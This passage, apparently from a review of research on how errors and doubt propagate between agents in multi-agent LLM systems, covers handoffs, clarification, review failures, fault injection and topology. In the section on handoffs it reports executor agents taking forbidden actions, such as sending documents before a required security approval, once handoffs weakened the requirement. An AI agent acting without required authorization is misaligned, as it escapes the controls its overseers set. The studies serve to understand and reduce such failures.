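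The API and tests workers both took the rule from the schema worker's summary, so the reviewer's three apparent pieces of evidence for it all come from one guess.

The schema worker passed on the rule without marking it as a guess, the workers that received the rule did not question it, and no one was assigned to check it against the company's accounts. Each of the three faults behind this error needs a different remedy. Marking the rule as a guess does not help if the next worker ignores the note, and a worker that questions the rule needs access to someone who knows the answer.

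The rule reached every worker that depended on it, so a missing communication link did not cause this error. If the API worker had not received the rule, it might have rounded to the nearest even number, and the joint test would have failed, exposing the error.

### How doubt disappears from a handoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain why a handoff tends to hide doubt. They imagine an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It picks the first query both times, so the next agent receives the same message whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie. The researchers measure the uncertainty that disappears by its entropy:

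H = −Σ p log p

The confident choice has an entropy of 0.33 bits, and the near-tie has 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. The chosen query does not indicate how uncertain the choice was.

Shi and colleagues found that telling the receiving model about the uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. In another test, on the very small model Qwen-1.5B, signals from inside the model showed its uncertainty better than a written description did. Builders who use commercial models usually can't read those signals, so a written note is the practical option. *LProp* (2026) points out, however, that detailed descriptions of doubt give later agents more to read.

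Even a written warning can become less effective at a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which an action lacked a required approval, such as sending a document outside a company before a security review. One agent reviewed the case, another wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action without seeing the original policy. The study compared ways of writing the handoff, using only the 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had correctly identified the problem.

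| How the handoff treated the missing approval | Requirement weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed on directly** | 0% | 0% |
| **Compressed, keeping a fixed set of fields** | 27.8% | 0% |
| **Repeatedly described as low-risk** | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| **Left for a later agent to settle** | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| **Compressed over several handoffs** | 97.2% | 31.9% |

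Compression over several handoffs damaged the most requirements, but leaving the approval to a later agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. In such a handoff, the approval may still be mentioned, but no one is clearly responsible for obtaining it anymore.

Sun and colleagues also replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executors. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the requirement reduced this rate to zero. Telling the executors to check for authorization reduced it to 1.6% but didn't repair the handoffs, so any later agent that relied on them would have the same problem.

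These percentages don't measure how often ordinary handoffs go wrong, because the researchers designed the handoff conditions to put pressure on the requirement. Their baseline instructions also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. The experiment is better evidence that wording can change what the next agent does, even when the facts and the executor stay the same.

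Structured forms are one remedy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel request passed to the next agent as a form with fields for the departure airport, date and cabin class, so that an empty field reveals a missing detail. But if every field must be filled in, the form can encourage an agent to guess. In the billing job, a field for the rounding rule would help only if the form also had a field for the rule's source.

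### Whether agents ask for clarification

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists failure to ask for clarification as 6.8% of the failures in MAST. Experiments that remove information give a better idea of how often agents ask when they should.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five obstacles in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The obstacles were missing details, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. Agents could call a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable person and answered a question only if it was about one of the obstacles. The table gives results for three of the four models. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

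| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Obstacles it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, database** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, database** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| **GPT-5.4, database** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, programming** | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming** | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
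| **GPT-5.4, programming** | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The pass rates fell so far partly because one unresolved obstacle was enough to fail a task. The last column is therefore a better measure of asking, and there no model asked about even half of the obstacles in the programming tasks. Newer models may ask more often. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it passed more tasks, including types it had not trained on.

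Agents found most obstacles only after starting work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An orchestrator that divides a job early can't ask about gaps that only the workers will find, so the workers need a way to send questions back.

Trinh and colleagues tested agents asking a person, whereas *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied questions between agents. The researchers sorted the errors in messages from 824 execution logs into four types. The most common, at 36.8%, was wrong or distorted results that later agents reused, which is close to what happened with the rounding rule. Missing details made up 29.1%. The researchers then added a small model that checked each handoff and asked a short question when it detected a problem. This raised accuracy by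 up to 4.69%, with less than 10% extra cost and delay.

In the billing job, asking the schema worker could reveal that the rounding rule was a guess, but only the user or the company's accounts could settle which rule was right. The agent also has to use the answer well. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 341 software tasks, found that asking questions improved both the written requirements and the code, but the models that asked most effectively did not necessarily write the best requirements.

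A more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to question its input. Meiklejohn describes an experiment called MAS-FIRE in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly. Few builders would write such an instruction, but many tell worker agents to follow a specification exactly, which may also discourage them from questioning it.

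### Reviews that approve the wrong work

To catch an assumption that everyone else accepted, a reviewer must compare the work with something outside it. Liu and colleagues, who studied how topology relates to failure types, describe a run in which a review failed to do this. A team was building a command-line file transfer tool, and the reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and checks for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and these were accepted as correct in the next review.

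The team used a shared message pool, so the tester had access to the reviewer's request. The tester did not act on it, and the next review did not check the new tests against the request. The tests may well have been correct for the square function, so a review that checked only their correctness would find nothing wrong. This is one run, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, but it shows that a team can have a communication channel and a review stage and still fail to check whether a request was met.

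Other failures of this kind are common in MAST. Meiklejohn gives the share of incorrect verification as 9.1%, slightly above the share for missing or incomplete verification. Assigning a reviewer addresses missing or incomplete checks more directly than incorrect ones.

Some reviewers lack the information they need. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested whether models acting as orchestrators gave each role the right instructions. Between 17.3% and 44.9% of the time, the models failed to give reviewer-type roles shared background they needed. For example, a billing reviewer who sees the schema worker's summary but not the original request can't tell that the user never specified a rounding rule.

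Adding reviewers and counting their votes may not help either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and gave them repeatedly to three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes a model chose the same wrong interpretation every time and gave no sign that anything was missing. Several reviewers running on the same model could therefore agree on the wrong rounding rule even if none of them had seen the schema worker's guess.

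### Faults injected at each stage of communication

The damage a bad message does also depends on where in the job it occurs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, such as managing a website and repairing software.

One taxonomy of communication faults separates the source of a fault, what the receiving agent observes, and the consequence for the team. For example, a network might lose data, causing an agent to miss a deadline and the task to stall. The same source can produce different observed faults. A fixed network delay led to a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. The receiving agent may also get a readable message with wrong or incomplete content, which is the type of fault closest to a handoff that leaves out a doubt.

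The researchers' software created faults by intercepting messages in transit between the sending and receiving agents. It could drop, delay or change a message without altering either agent's reasoning. The study distinguished four stages.

| Stage | What the message carries | Example in the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| **I1** | The initial task | The orchestrator receives the user's request |
| **I2** | A request for an action | A worker receives an instruction to inspect the database |
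| **I3** | An observation | The database returns its current structure |
| **I4** | Results and evidence for a checker or decision-maker | The reviewer receives the finished schema and the reasons for it |

Zhou and colleagues did not inject faults at I1, because a fault there could stop the work from starting. At the other stages, they compared three workflows. The sequential workflow was a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor assigned the work and received the results, which makes it a centralized topology. The "flat" workflow was the sequential chain with a direct link added from the worker to the decision-maker, so it was not a fully connected team of peers.

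The next table shows success rates on website administration tasks when a message was lost. Each range covers three models, and the comparison includes only runs whose fault-free versions succeeded.

| Workflow | Loss at I2 | Loss at I3 | Loss at I4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential** | 56.2–90.7% | 35.4–75.9% | 0% |
| **Hierarchical** | 55.1–94.6% | 34.7–75.0% | 0% |
| **Flat** | 55.1–87.0% | 34.7–78.6% | 94.4–100% |

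Many runs survived a loss at I3 because the worker was still using its tools and could check the data again. The researchers examined 110 runs with a loss at I3, all on one model in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. In 82 of them the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A loss at I4 came after the worker had finished using its tools, so no agent checked the data again.

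The danger of a fault depends on whether the team can still get the missing information afterward, so a late stage is not always the most dangerous. In three of the other four groups of tasks, no run recovered from a loss at I2 or I3, because the workers never went back for the information.

The flat workflow did well at I4 because its extra link carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The copy gave little protection against earlier faults, since the worker had not yet produced the evidence. The result supports having a second source of information more than it supports flat teams in general. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because in some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure unless the right evidence had also reached the end of the workflow.

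Architecture still made more difference than the choice of model. Across a matched set of faulty runs, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The study used three fairly small or inexpensive models, so a leading model might rescue more.

The hardest faults to notice left the message readable. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing and zero when an evidence message was lost entirely. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence.

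A successful result can hide the same problem. In a separate test, every faulty run with the flat workflow succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. Checking for the required evidence and fetching it again when something was missing removed these errors, but only if the fresh evidence came from an unaffected source. When the researchers damaged every source, none of the 18 runs in either the sequential or the flat workflow recovered. Likewise, a second copy of the schema worker's summary would only repeat its rounding rule, so the reviewer would have to consult the company's accounts.

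### When agents share information but fail to combine it

Adding communication channels may not prevent every failure, because missing information is not the only cause. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that described the file-transfer run, tested teams in which every agent could communicate with every other. Each agent held part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, and every agent had to submit the complete answer.

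The 1,620 experiments covered every combination of 30 tasks, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three models and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts to everyone and shared files). The agents often organised themselves sensibly. To find the largest number, for instance, they sent their data to one agent, which is efficient for that task.

Even so, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of only 36.9%. Single agents with all the data did better. Given as much data as a two-agent team, a single agent on GPT-OSS-120B solved 80% of the hardest tasks, while the team solved 41%. Given as much data as a 50-agent team, the single agent solved 26.7% and the team solved none.

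*Silo-Bench* attributes these results to a gap between communication and reasoning, in which agents exchange the information they need but can't combine it. The logs support this only in part. Of the roughly 300 runs the researchers classified, 28.6% had a wrong calculation after all the data had arrived. In one, an agent submitted 619 instead of 620. But in 37.2%, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others, even though it had the channels it needed. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100. Both problems could occur in the same run.

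Over 95% of runs included some form of checking, whether they succeeded or failed. An auditor therefore learns little just because an agent says it has verified the answer.

The models in *Silo-Bench* are well behind current ones, and Claude Mythos 5's success in the hidden-profile experiment suggests that newer models combine scattered facts better. The *Silo-Bench* results still count against more channels as a general fix, because the teams had every link they needed and would score 100% on congruence.

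Extra communication did help in the Django experiment by Xia and colleagues, where the message gave the receiving agent a specific, correct fact it lacked. In *Silo-Bench*, agents had to decide when they had enough information and then combine many pieces of data, and an extra channel does neither for them. In the billing job, workers with another channel would still pass along the same wrong rounding rule unless one of them asked where it came from.

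## How an error spreads through the communication graph

How far an error spreads depends on the communication topology, which researchers often model as a graph, and on what each agent does with a wrong message. For example, a wrong rounding rule does more damage if it reaches four workers than if it reaches one, and it does none if the first worker to receive it corrects it.

### Errors in a chain of five agents

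Suppose five agents work in a chain, and each has a probability of 0.05 of adding an error that later agents pass on. If the errors are independent, the probability of a faulty run is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A builder could add a check after every step. If each check catches 60% of new errors, an agent's chance of adding an uncaught error falls to 0.02, and the probability of a faulty run falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10. A single check at the end that catches 60% of faulty runs lowers that probability to 0.4 × 0.23, or about 0.09.

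The single final check does slightly better than the five checks only because the calculation assumes that the team fixes every error in a run once the final check finds one. The five checks have to catch each error separately.

The calculation also assumes that an error is as easy to detect at the end as when an agent makes it. That is doubtful, because Shi and colleagues showed that a handoff hides how uncertain a choice was. If the final check catches fewer than about 58% of faulty runs, the five checks do better.

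Repairs also take more work when an error is found late. If the team has to redo every step from the error onward, an error found at the end means redoing three steps on average, compared with one step when a check follows each agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faulty work had built up by the time a correction arrived. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9. These figures measure the amount of faulty work, which is almost bound to grow with time, but not how hard it was to repair.

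### When agents make the same mistakes

The calculation for the chain treats errors as independent, which is unlikely when the agents run on the same model. If all five agents erred on exactly the same runs, only 5% of runs would be faulty, but a checker on that model would probably miss those errors too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

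FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, a false claim gets past both 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the rate is 5%, ten times as high.

Using a checker from a different model family may do little to reduce the errors that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, mainly using probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also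 fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because a less accurate partner increases p₁p₂ in the formula, even if its errors are less correlated. A builder should therefore care more about a checker's accuracy than about its family. Each pair of models in this study judged the same fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's work.

Models that get a question wrong also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

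Voting can't remove an error that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. Some of the vote's shortfall may come from including weaker models, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

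### A hub and four workers

Now suppose a hub agent writes instructions for four workers. Each of the five agents has an error rate of 0.05, and any error by the hub spoils all four workers' outputs. The table compares the hub's errors with the workers' own.

| | Errors by the hub | Errors by the workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected number of wrong outputs** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Chance that at least one output is wrong** | 5% | 18.5% |
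| **Chance that all four outputs are wrong** | 5% | 0.0006% |

On average, the hub's errors spoil as many outputs as those of all four workers combined, but a single hub error spoils every output. If a run succeeds only when every part is right, the workers' errors cause more failed runs than the hub's. But the hub's errors are harder to notice because they leave no correct part to compare with the wrong ones.

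Xie and colleagues planted an error in either the hub or a worker in two agent frameworks with a star topology. The infection rate from the hub was 100% in both frameworks, while the rate from a worker was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These figures measure how far an error spreads from each position. The overall damage also depends on how often the hub and workers make errors, which the experiment did not measure because the researchers planted every error.

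### A model of adoption and recovery

The calculations for the chain and the hub assume that agents pass on every error they receive. Xie and colleagues replace this assumption with two rates. The adoption rate, β, is the probability that an agent adopts the error after receiving a message that contains it. The recovery rate, δ, is the probability that an agent holding the error drops it in the next round.

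The graph enters the model through its adjacency matrix, A. The entry a_ij is 1 if agent i receives agent j's output, and 0 otherwise. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the error and keep it, and the second covers agents that adopt it. The product is the probability that none of the incoming messages leads the agent to adopt the error. If β is 0.4, an agent adopts the error with probability 0.4 when one neighbour sends it, and with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, when three do. The model treats the three messages as independent attempts, even if all three neighbours copied the error from the same source.

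From this rule, Xie and colleagues derive a test for whether an error that few agents hold will start to multiply. It does so if

βλ > δ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, a number that grows as messages have more ways to circulate. For five agents, λ is 4 if everyone messages everyone and 2 in a star with two-way links. In a one-way chain it is 0, so by this test an error can never multiply in a chain. Yet in the researchers' own chain runs, the tracked item reached 92% of the agents. The test identifies errors that keep circulating, but an error can also pass once from each agent to the next and end up everywhere.

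To estimate the two rates, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 runs per topology. They gave one agent a meaningless codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the codeword.

| Topology | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Star with two-way links** | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| **One-way chain** | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
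| **Chain with some backward links** | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| **Everyone linked to everyone** | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model's curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each curve has two adjustable rates and only four points to match. If the rate β measured only how readily an agent accepts a message, it should be similar in every topology, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. Perhaps each message has less influence when an agent receives four at once, in which case β depends partly on the graph. The recovery rates are also a poor measure of how often agents correct false statements, because the codeword was not an error and agents had little reason to drop it.

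In a second experiment, the researchers put a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source, in one agent's instructions in each of six frameworks. In chains, the notice advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub adopted it. In decentralized teams with a shared conversation, it spread almost immediately. The codeword had spread more slowly in the decentralized team than in the star, but the notice took no more than three steps in either. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, even though the teams included reviewers.

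Topology therefore affected the error's path and speed more than how far it eventually spread. But the notice had unusual authority because it was part of an agent's instructions, and nothing suggests that the other agents could have known it was out of date.

### Sparse and dense links

The links that spread an error also spread corrections. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in teams of six agents that answered general-knowledge questions. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had answered incorrectly. They counted how often the team's final answer flipped in each set as they varied the links from a chain to a fully connected team.

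The chain was up to 19% less sensitive to the wrong answer than the fully connected team, but the fully connected team was 10.5% more sensitive to the right answer. Teams with an intermediate number of links were the most accurate. The sensitivity measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in flipped answers was probably larger than these figures.

The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so these effects may be larger or smaller today. All six agents answered the same question, so there were no technical dependencies between them for the links to match. That may be why two methods for choosing which links to keep did no better than a random graph with a similar number of links. In a job like the billing one, removing the link between the schema and API workers would have a very different effect from removing one between tests and documentation.

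Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, turn the trade-off into a theorem. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, so a target for accuracy sets a minimum number of links per agent, k*. To stop an error from multiplying, each agent that holds it must pass it on to fewer than one other on average. If every agent has k links, both conditions hold when

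k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

where q is the probability that an agent exposed to the error adopts it, and τ is the amount of exposure each link creates while the sender holds the error.

In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and reaching 90% accuracy requires at least 16 links per agent. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, the upper limit is 25 links per agent, so a range of designs works. If q doubles to two thirds, the limit falls to 12.5 and no design meets both conditions. The minimum of 16 assumes that agents err independently. Real models share many errors, so they may need more links to reach the same accuracy, or may be unable to reach it.

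The upper limit assumes that each new link adds exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider senders who each divide a fixed communication budget, b, among their recipients. The average number of new adopters is then qb regardless of the number of links, because each recipient gets less as links are added. Denser links therefore make an error more likely to spread widely only if each link doesn't carry proportionally less as links are added. An orchestrator that copies the same full brief to every worker resembles the first case, and one that divides a fixed amount of material among them is closer to the second.

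The researchers also tested six agents running on xAI's grok-4.3 model on 36 fictional tasks. They planted a false claim in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

| Neighbours | Average number that adopted the claim | Share that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.667 | one third |
| **4** | 1.333 | one third |
| **5** | 1.667 | one third |

The share of neighbours that adopted the claim stayed constant because of how the experiment was set up, so it doesn't establish that links control exposure while agents control adoption. Each agent saw a reliability rating for its own source and a rating of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever rating was higher, or said it was unsure if they were equal. Two of the six agents had sources rated below 0.80, so on average one third of the neighbours adopted the claim. The test confirms that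 more links expose more agents when each link carries the full message. It doesn't measure how often agents would adopt an ordinary error.

### When agents correct what they receive

Errors can also become less common as work passes along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote and revised texts on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes. They scored each text from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third.

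The researchers also traced individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| **Corrected it** | 35.2% |
| **Kept an unsupported claim** | 21.3% |
| **Weakened an unsupported claim** | 19.4% |
| **Deleted it** | 11.4% |
| **Made an unsupported claim worse** | 7.3% |
| **Distorted or removed a correct claim** | 3.8% |
| **Changed its meaning in another way** | 1.6% |

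Some of the improvement came with a loss of correct information. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a vaguer text can score better on unsupported claims by making fewer claims overall.

Part of the improvement also came from the choice of models. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the first and last scores belong to different models. In a separate test of all six orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, lower than the 0.422 it scored when it wrote first, so revising earlier work did help. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored lower still, at 0.263 and 0.271. All six chains used the same three models, so the difference between them came from the order.

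These results look very different from those of Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice reached almost every agent. The likely reason is that a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it already knows, but it has no such knowledge about a particular company's data sources. The wrong rounding rule is more like the planted notice in this respect.

An agent can also replace a correct message with its own error, which the model of adoption and recovery doesn't allow for. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict from a finished trace whether each agent was wrong. The program estimates separate effects for correct and incorrect senders, so it can represent an agent that adopts an error, corrects one or overrides a right answer. For the final answer, its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance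 and 1 is perfect, was about 0.05 higher on average than that of an established baseline. In chains, following the risk back through several agents added 0.03. The gains are modest and the teams ran on very small models, but the results suggest that the way an agent responds to a message holds information that its own output doesn't.

### Predicting the result from each agent's response

If the graph and the agents' responses together determine how an error spreads, researchers should be able to predict what the whole team will do by measuring each agent separately. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPA, a method for doing this.

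REPA runs the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. REPA uses many such pairs of runs to estimate two matrices for each agent. Matrix A describes how changes in the messages sent to the agent alter its input, and matrix M describes how changes in its input alter its output.

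The method then combines the matrices in the order in which the agents work. For a chain of two agents, the predicted change in the final output is

y = M₂A₂M₁x

where x is the change in the first agent's input. If an error can reach the end by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions. It needs only the initial change and the graph to make a prediction, so it doesn't look at the agents' later messages in the run it is predicting.

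Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate and a mesh, with three base models from the Qwen family. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final output. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same order. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without modelling the steps between, averaged 0.47.

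REPA did much less well at predicting the size of a change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. It is therefore better suited to identifying which position in a team to worry about than to forecasting how much damage an error will do. The model that scored the changes for this test could see a description of the inserted error, though it was told to ignore the description.

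Some of REPA's advantage probably comes from taking into account where the error enters. The direct regression used one formula for every entry point in a workflow, but the entry point greatly affected accuracy. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the base model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Greater model ability gave little protection against errors in the shared input. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points.

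The same approach can help choose which agent to repair. In a separate test, the researchers disabled one or two agents so that they produced only placeholders, then let each repair method restore one agent's instructions. REPA's method subtracts from each agent's deterioration the part inherited from earlier agents, then restores the agent with the most left over. This raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of the intact team, and did better than restoring a random agent, the last agent or the one whose output had changed most. But a placeholder is easier to spot than a plausible false claim, and the method compared each faulty run with a healthy run of the same team, which someone investigating a real failure may not have.

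### How much the graph matters

How much the graph matters depends on how readily agents accept errors. Suppose the first of five agents makes an error, and each agent that receives it accepts it with probability 0.9. In a chain, the last agent adopts the error only if all four receiving agents accept it, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the first agent instead sends its work directly to the other four, the last agent adopts the error with probability 90%, about 1.4 times as high as in the chain.

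If agents accept the error only half the time, it has a 6% chance of reaching the last agent in the chain and a 50% chance with direct links. If they always accept it, the error reaches the last agent in both cases.

Agents repeated the codeword readily and almost never dropped it, which may explain why it reached at least 82% of agents in every topology that Xie and colleagues fitted. The graph should matter more for claims that agents can check, but Jamshidi and colleagues studied such claims only in chains. A good test would plant two errors in the same teams, one that agents could recognise from their own knowledge and one that they couldn't, then change the links between agents and compare how much each error's reach changes.

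## Whether a central orchestrator contains errors or concentrates them

In a centralized team, every worker's result passes through the orchestrator, which can stop an error before it reaches the user or another worker. This central position also lets the orchestrator's own mistakes reach every worker at once. Both effects can occur in the same team, and which is larger depends on what the orchestrator can see and how closely the workers follow its instructions.

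The orchestrator can stop an error only if it sees the faulty part of the result and can tell that it is wrong. In the billing job, it could catch the mismatch between cents and dollars by reading the finished code, but not by reading two summaries saying the work is complete. The orchestrator's own mistakes can spread only if the workers have nothing else to check its instructions against. If it misreads the request and tells all four workers that the company needs only euros, the finished parts will be consistent with each other but wrong.

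An orchestrator's review reduces failures only if it fixes enough of the workers' errors to outweigh the orchestrator's own. In the earlier example of a hub and four workers, each with an error rate of 5%, the workers' errors alone cause 18.5% of runs to fail. If the hub is an orchestrator that catches and fixes 60% of those errors, the failure rate falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁴, or about 12%, including the orchestrator's own mistakes. If it catches none, the rate rises to about 23%. The orchestrator has to fix about a quarter of the workers' errors to keep the rate at 18.5%.

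### One agent and four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three workers. In the independent team, the workers never communicate and a final step combines their answers. The centralized team adds an orchestrator, which directs the workers and reviews their output for up to five rounds. In the decentralized team, the three agents debate as peers for three rounds. The hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some messages between workers.

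The preprint covers 180 configurations, with nine models and four benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have much stronger successors. The table gives the single agent's success rate on each benchmark and each team's change relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance Agent (financial analysis)** | 34.9% | +80.9% | +74.5% | +57% |
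| **Workbench (office tasks)** | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.7% | −11% |
| **BrowseComp-Plus (web research)** | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| **PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft)** | 56.8% | −50.4% | −41.4% | −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between the first and last rows to how much the parts of each task depend on one another. Separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and competitors and then combine what they find. In PlanCraft, each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step uses, so agents can't divide the work into independent parts.

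The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and say they matched computing budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, but other figures in the preprint cast doubt on this. A single agent was allowed 10 iterations, a decentralized team 27 in total, and the workers in a centralized team 45. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized teams at almost the same success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. The teams probably had more computation, so their gains may be overstated and their losses understated.

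### What error amplification measures

The preprint's most striking result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. It defines error amplification as the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's:

A = E(team) / E(single)

The reported values can't be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks overall, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. A revised version of the preprint resolves this by distinguishing "trace-level" amplification, which the researchers calculate from the text of execution traces, from a task-level measure that compares failures. The large values are trace-level. The last column below applies the formula to the overall success rates.

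| Architecture | Success rate | Average turns | Trace-level amplification | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| **Centralized** | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| **Hybrid** | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| **Decentralized** | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| **Independent** | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |

Decentralized teams had nearly twice the trace-level error amplification of centralized teams but succeeded slightly more often. Choosing an orchestrator for its lower amplification figure of 4.4 would therefore not improve overall success. Only the independent teams, in which no agent reviewed another's work, failed noticeably more often than a single agent.

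Counts of factual errors also suggest that review matters more than having a central orchestrator. Kim and colleagues found 22.7% fewer such errors on average in teams with review by an orchestrator or by peers, and 4.6% more in independent teams. The benefit varied with the kind of error.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving out something established earlier** | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
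| **Contradicting itself** | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
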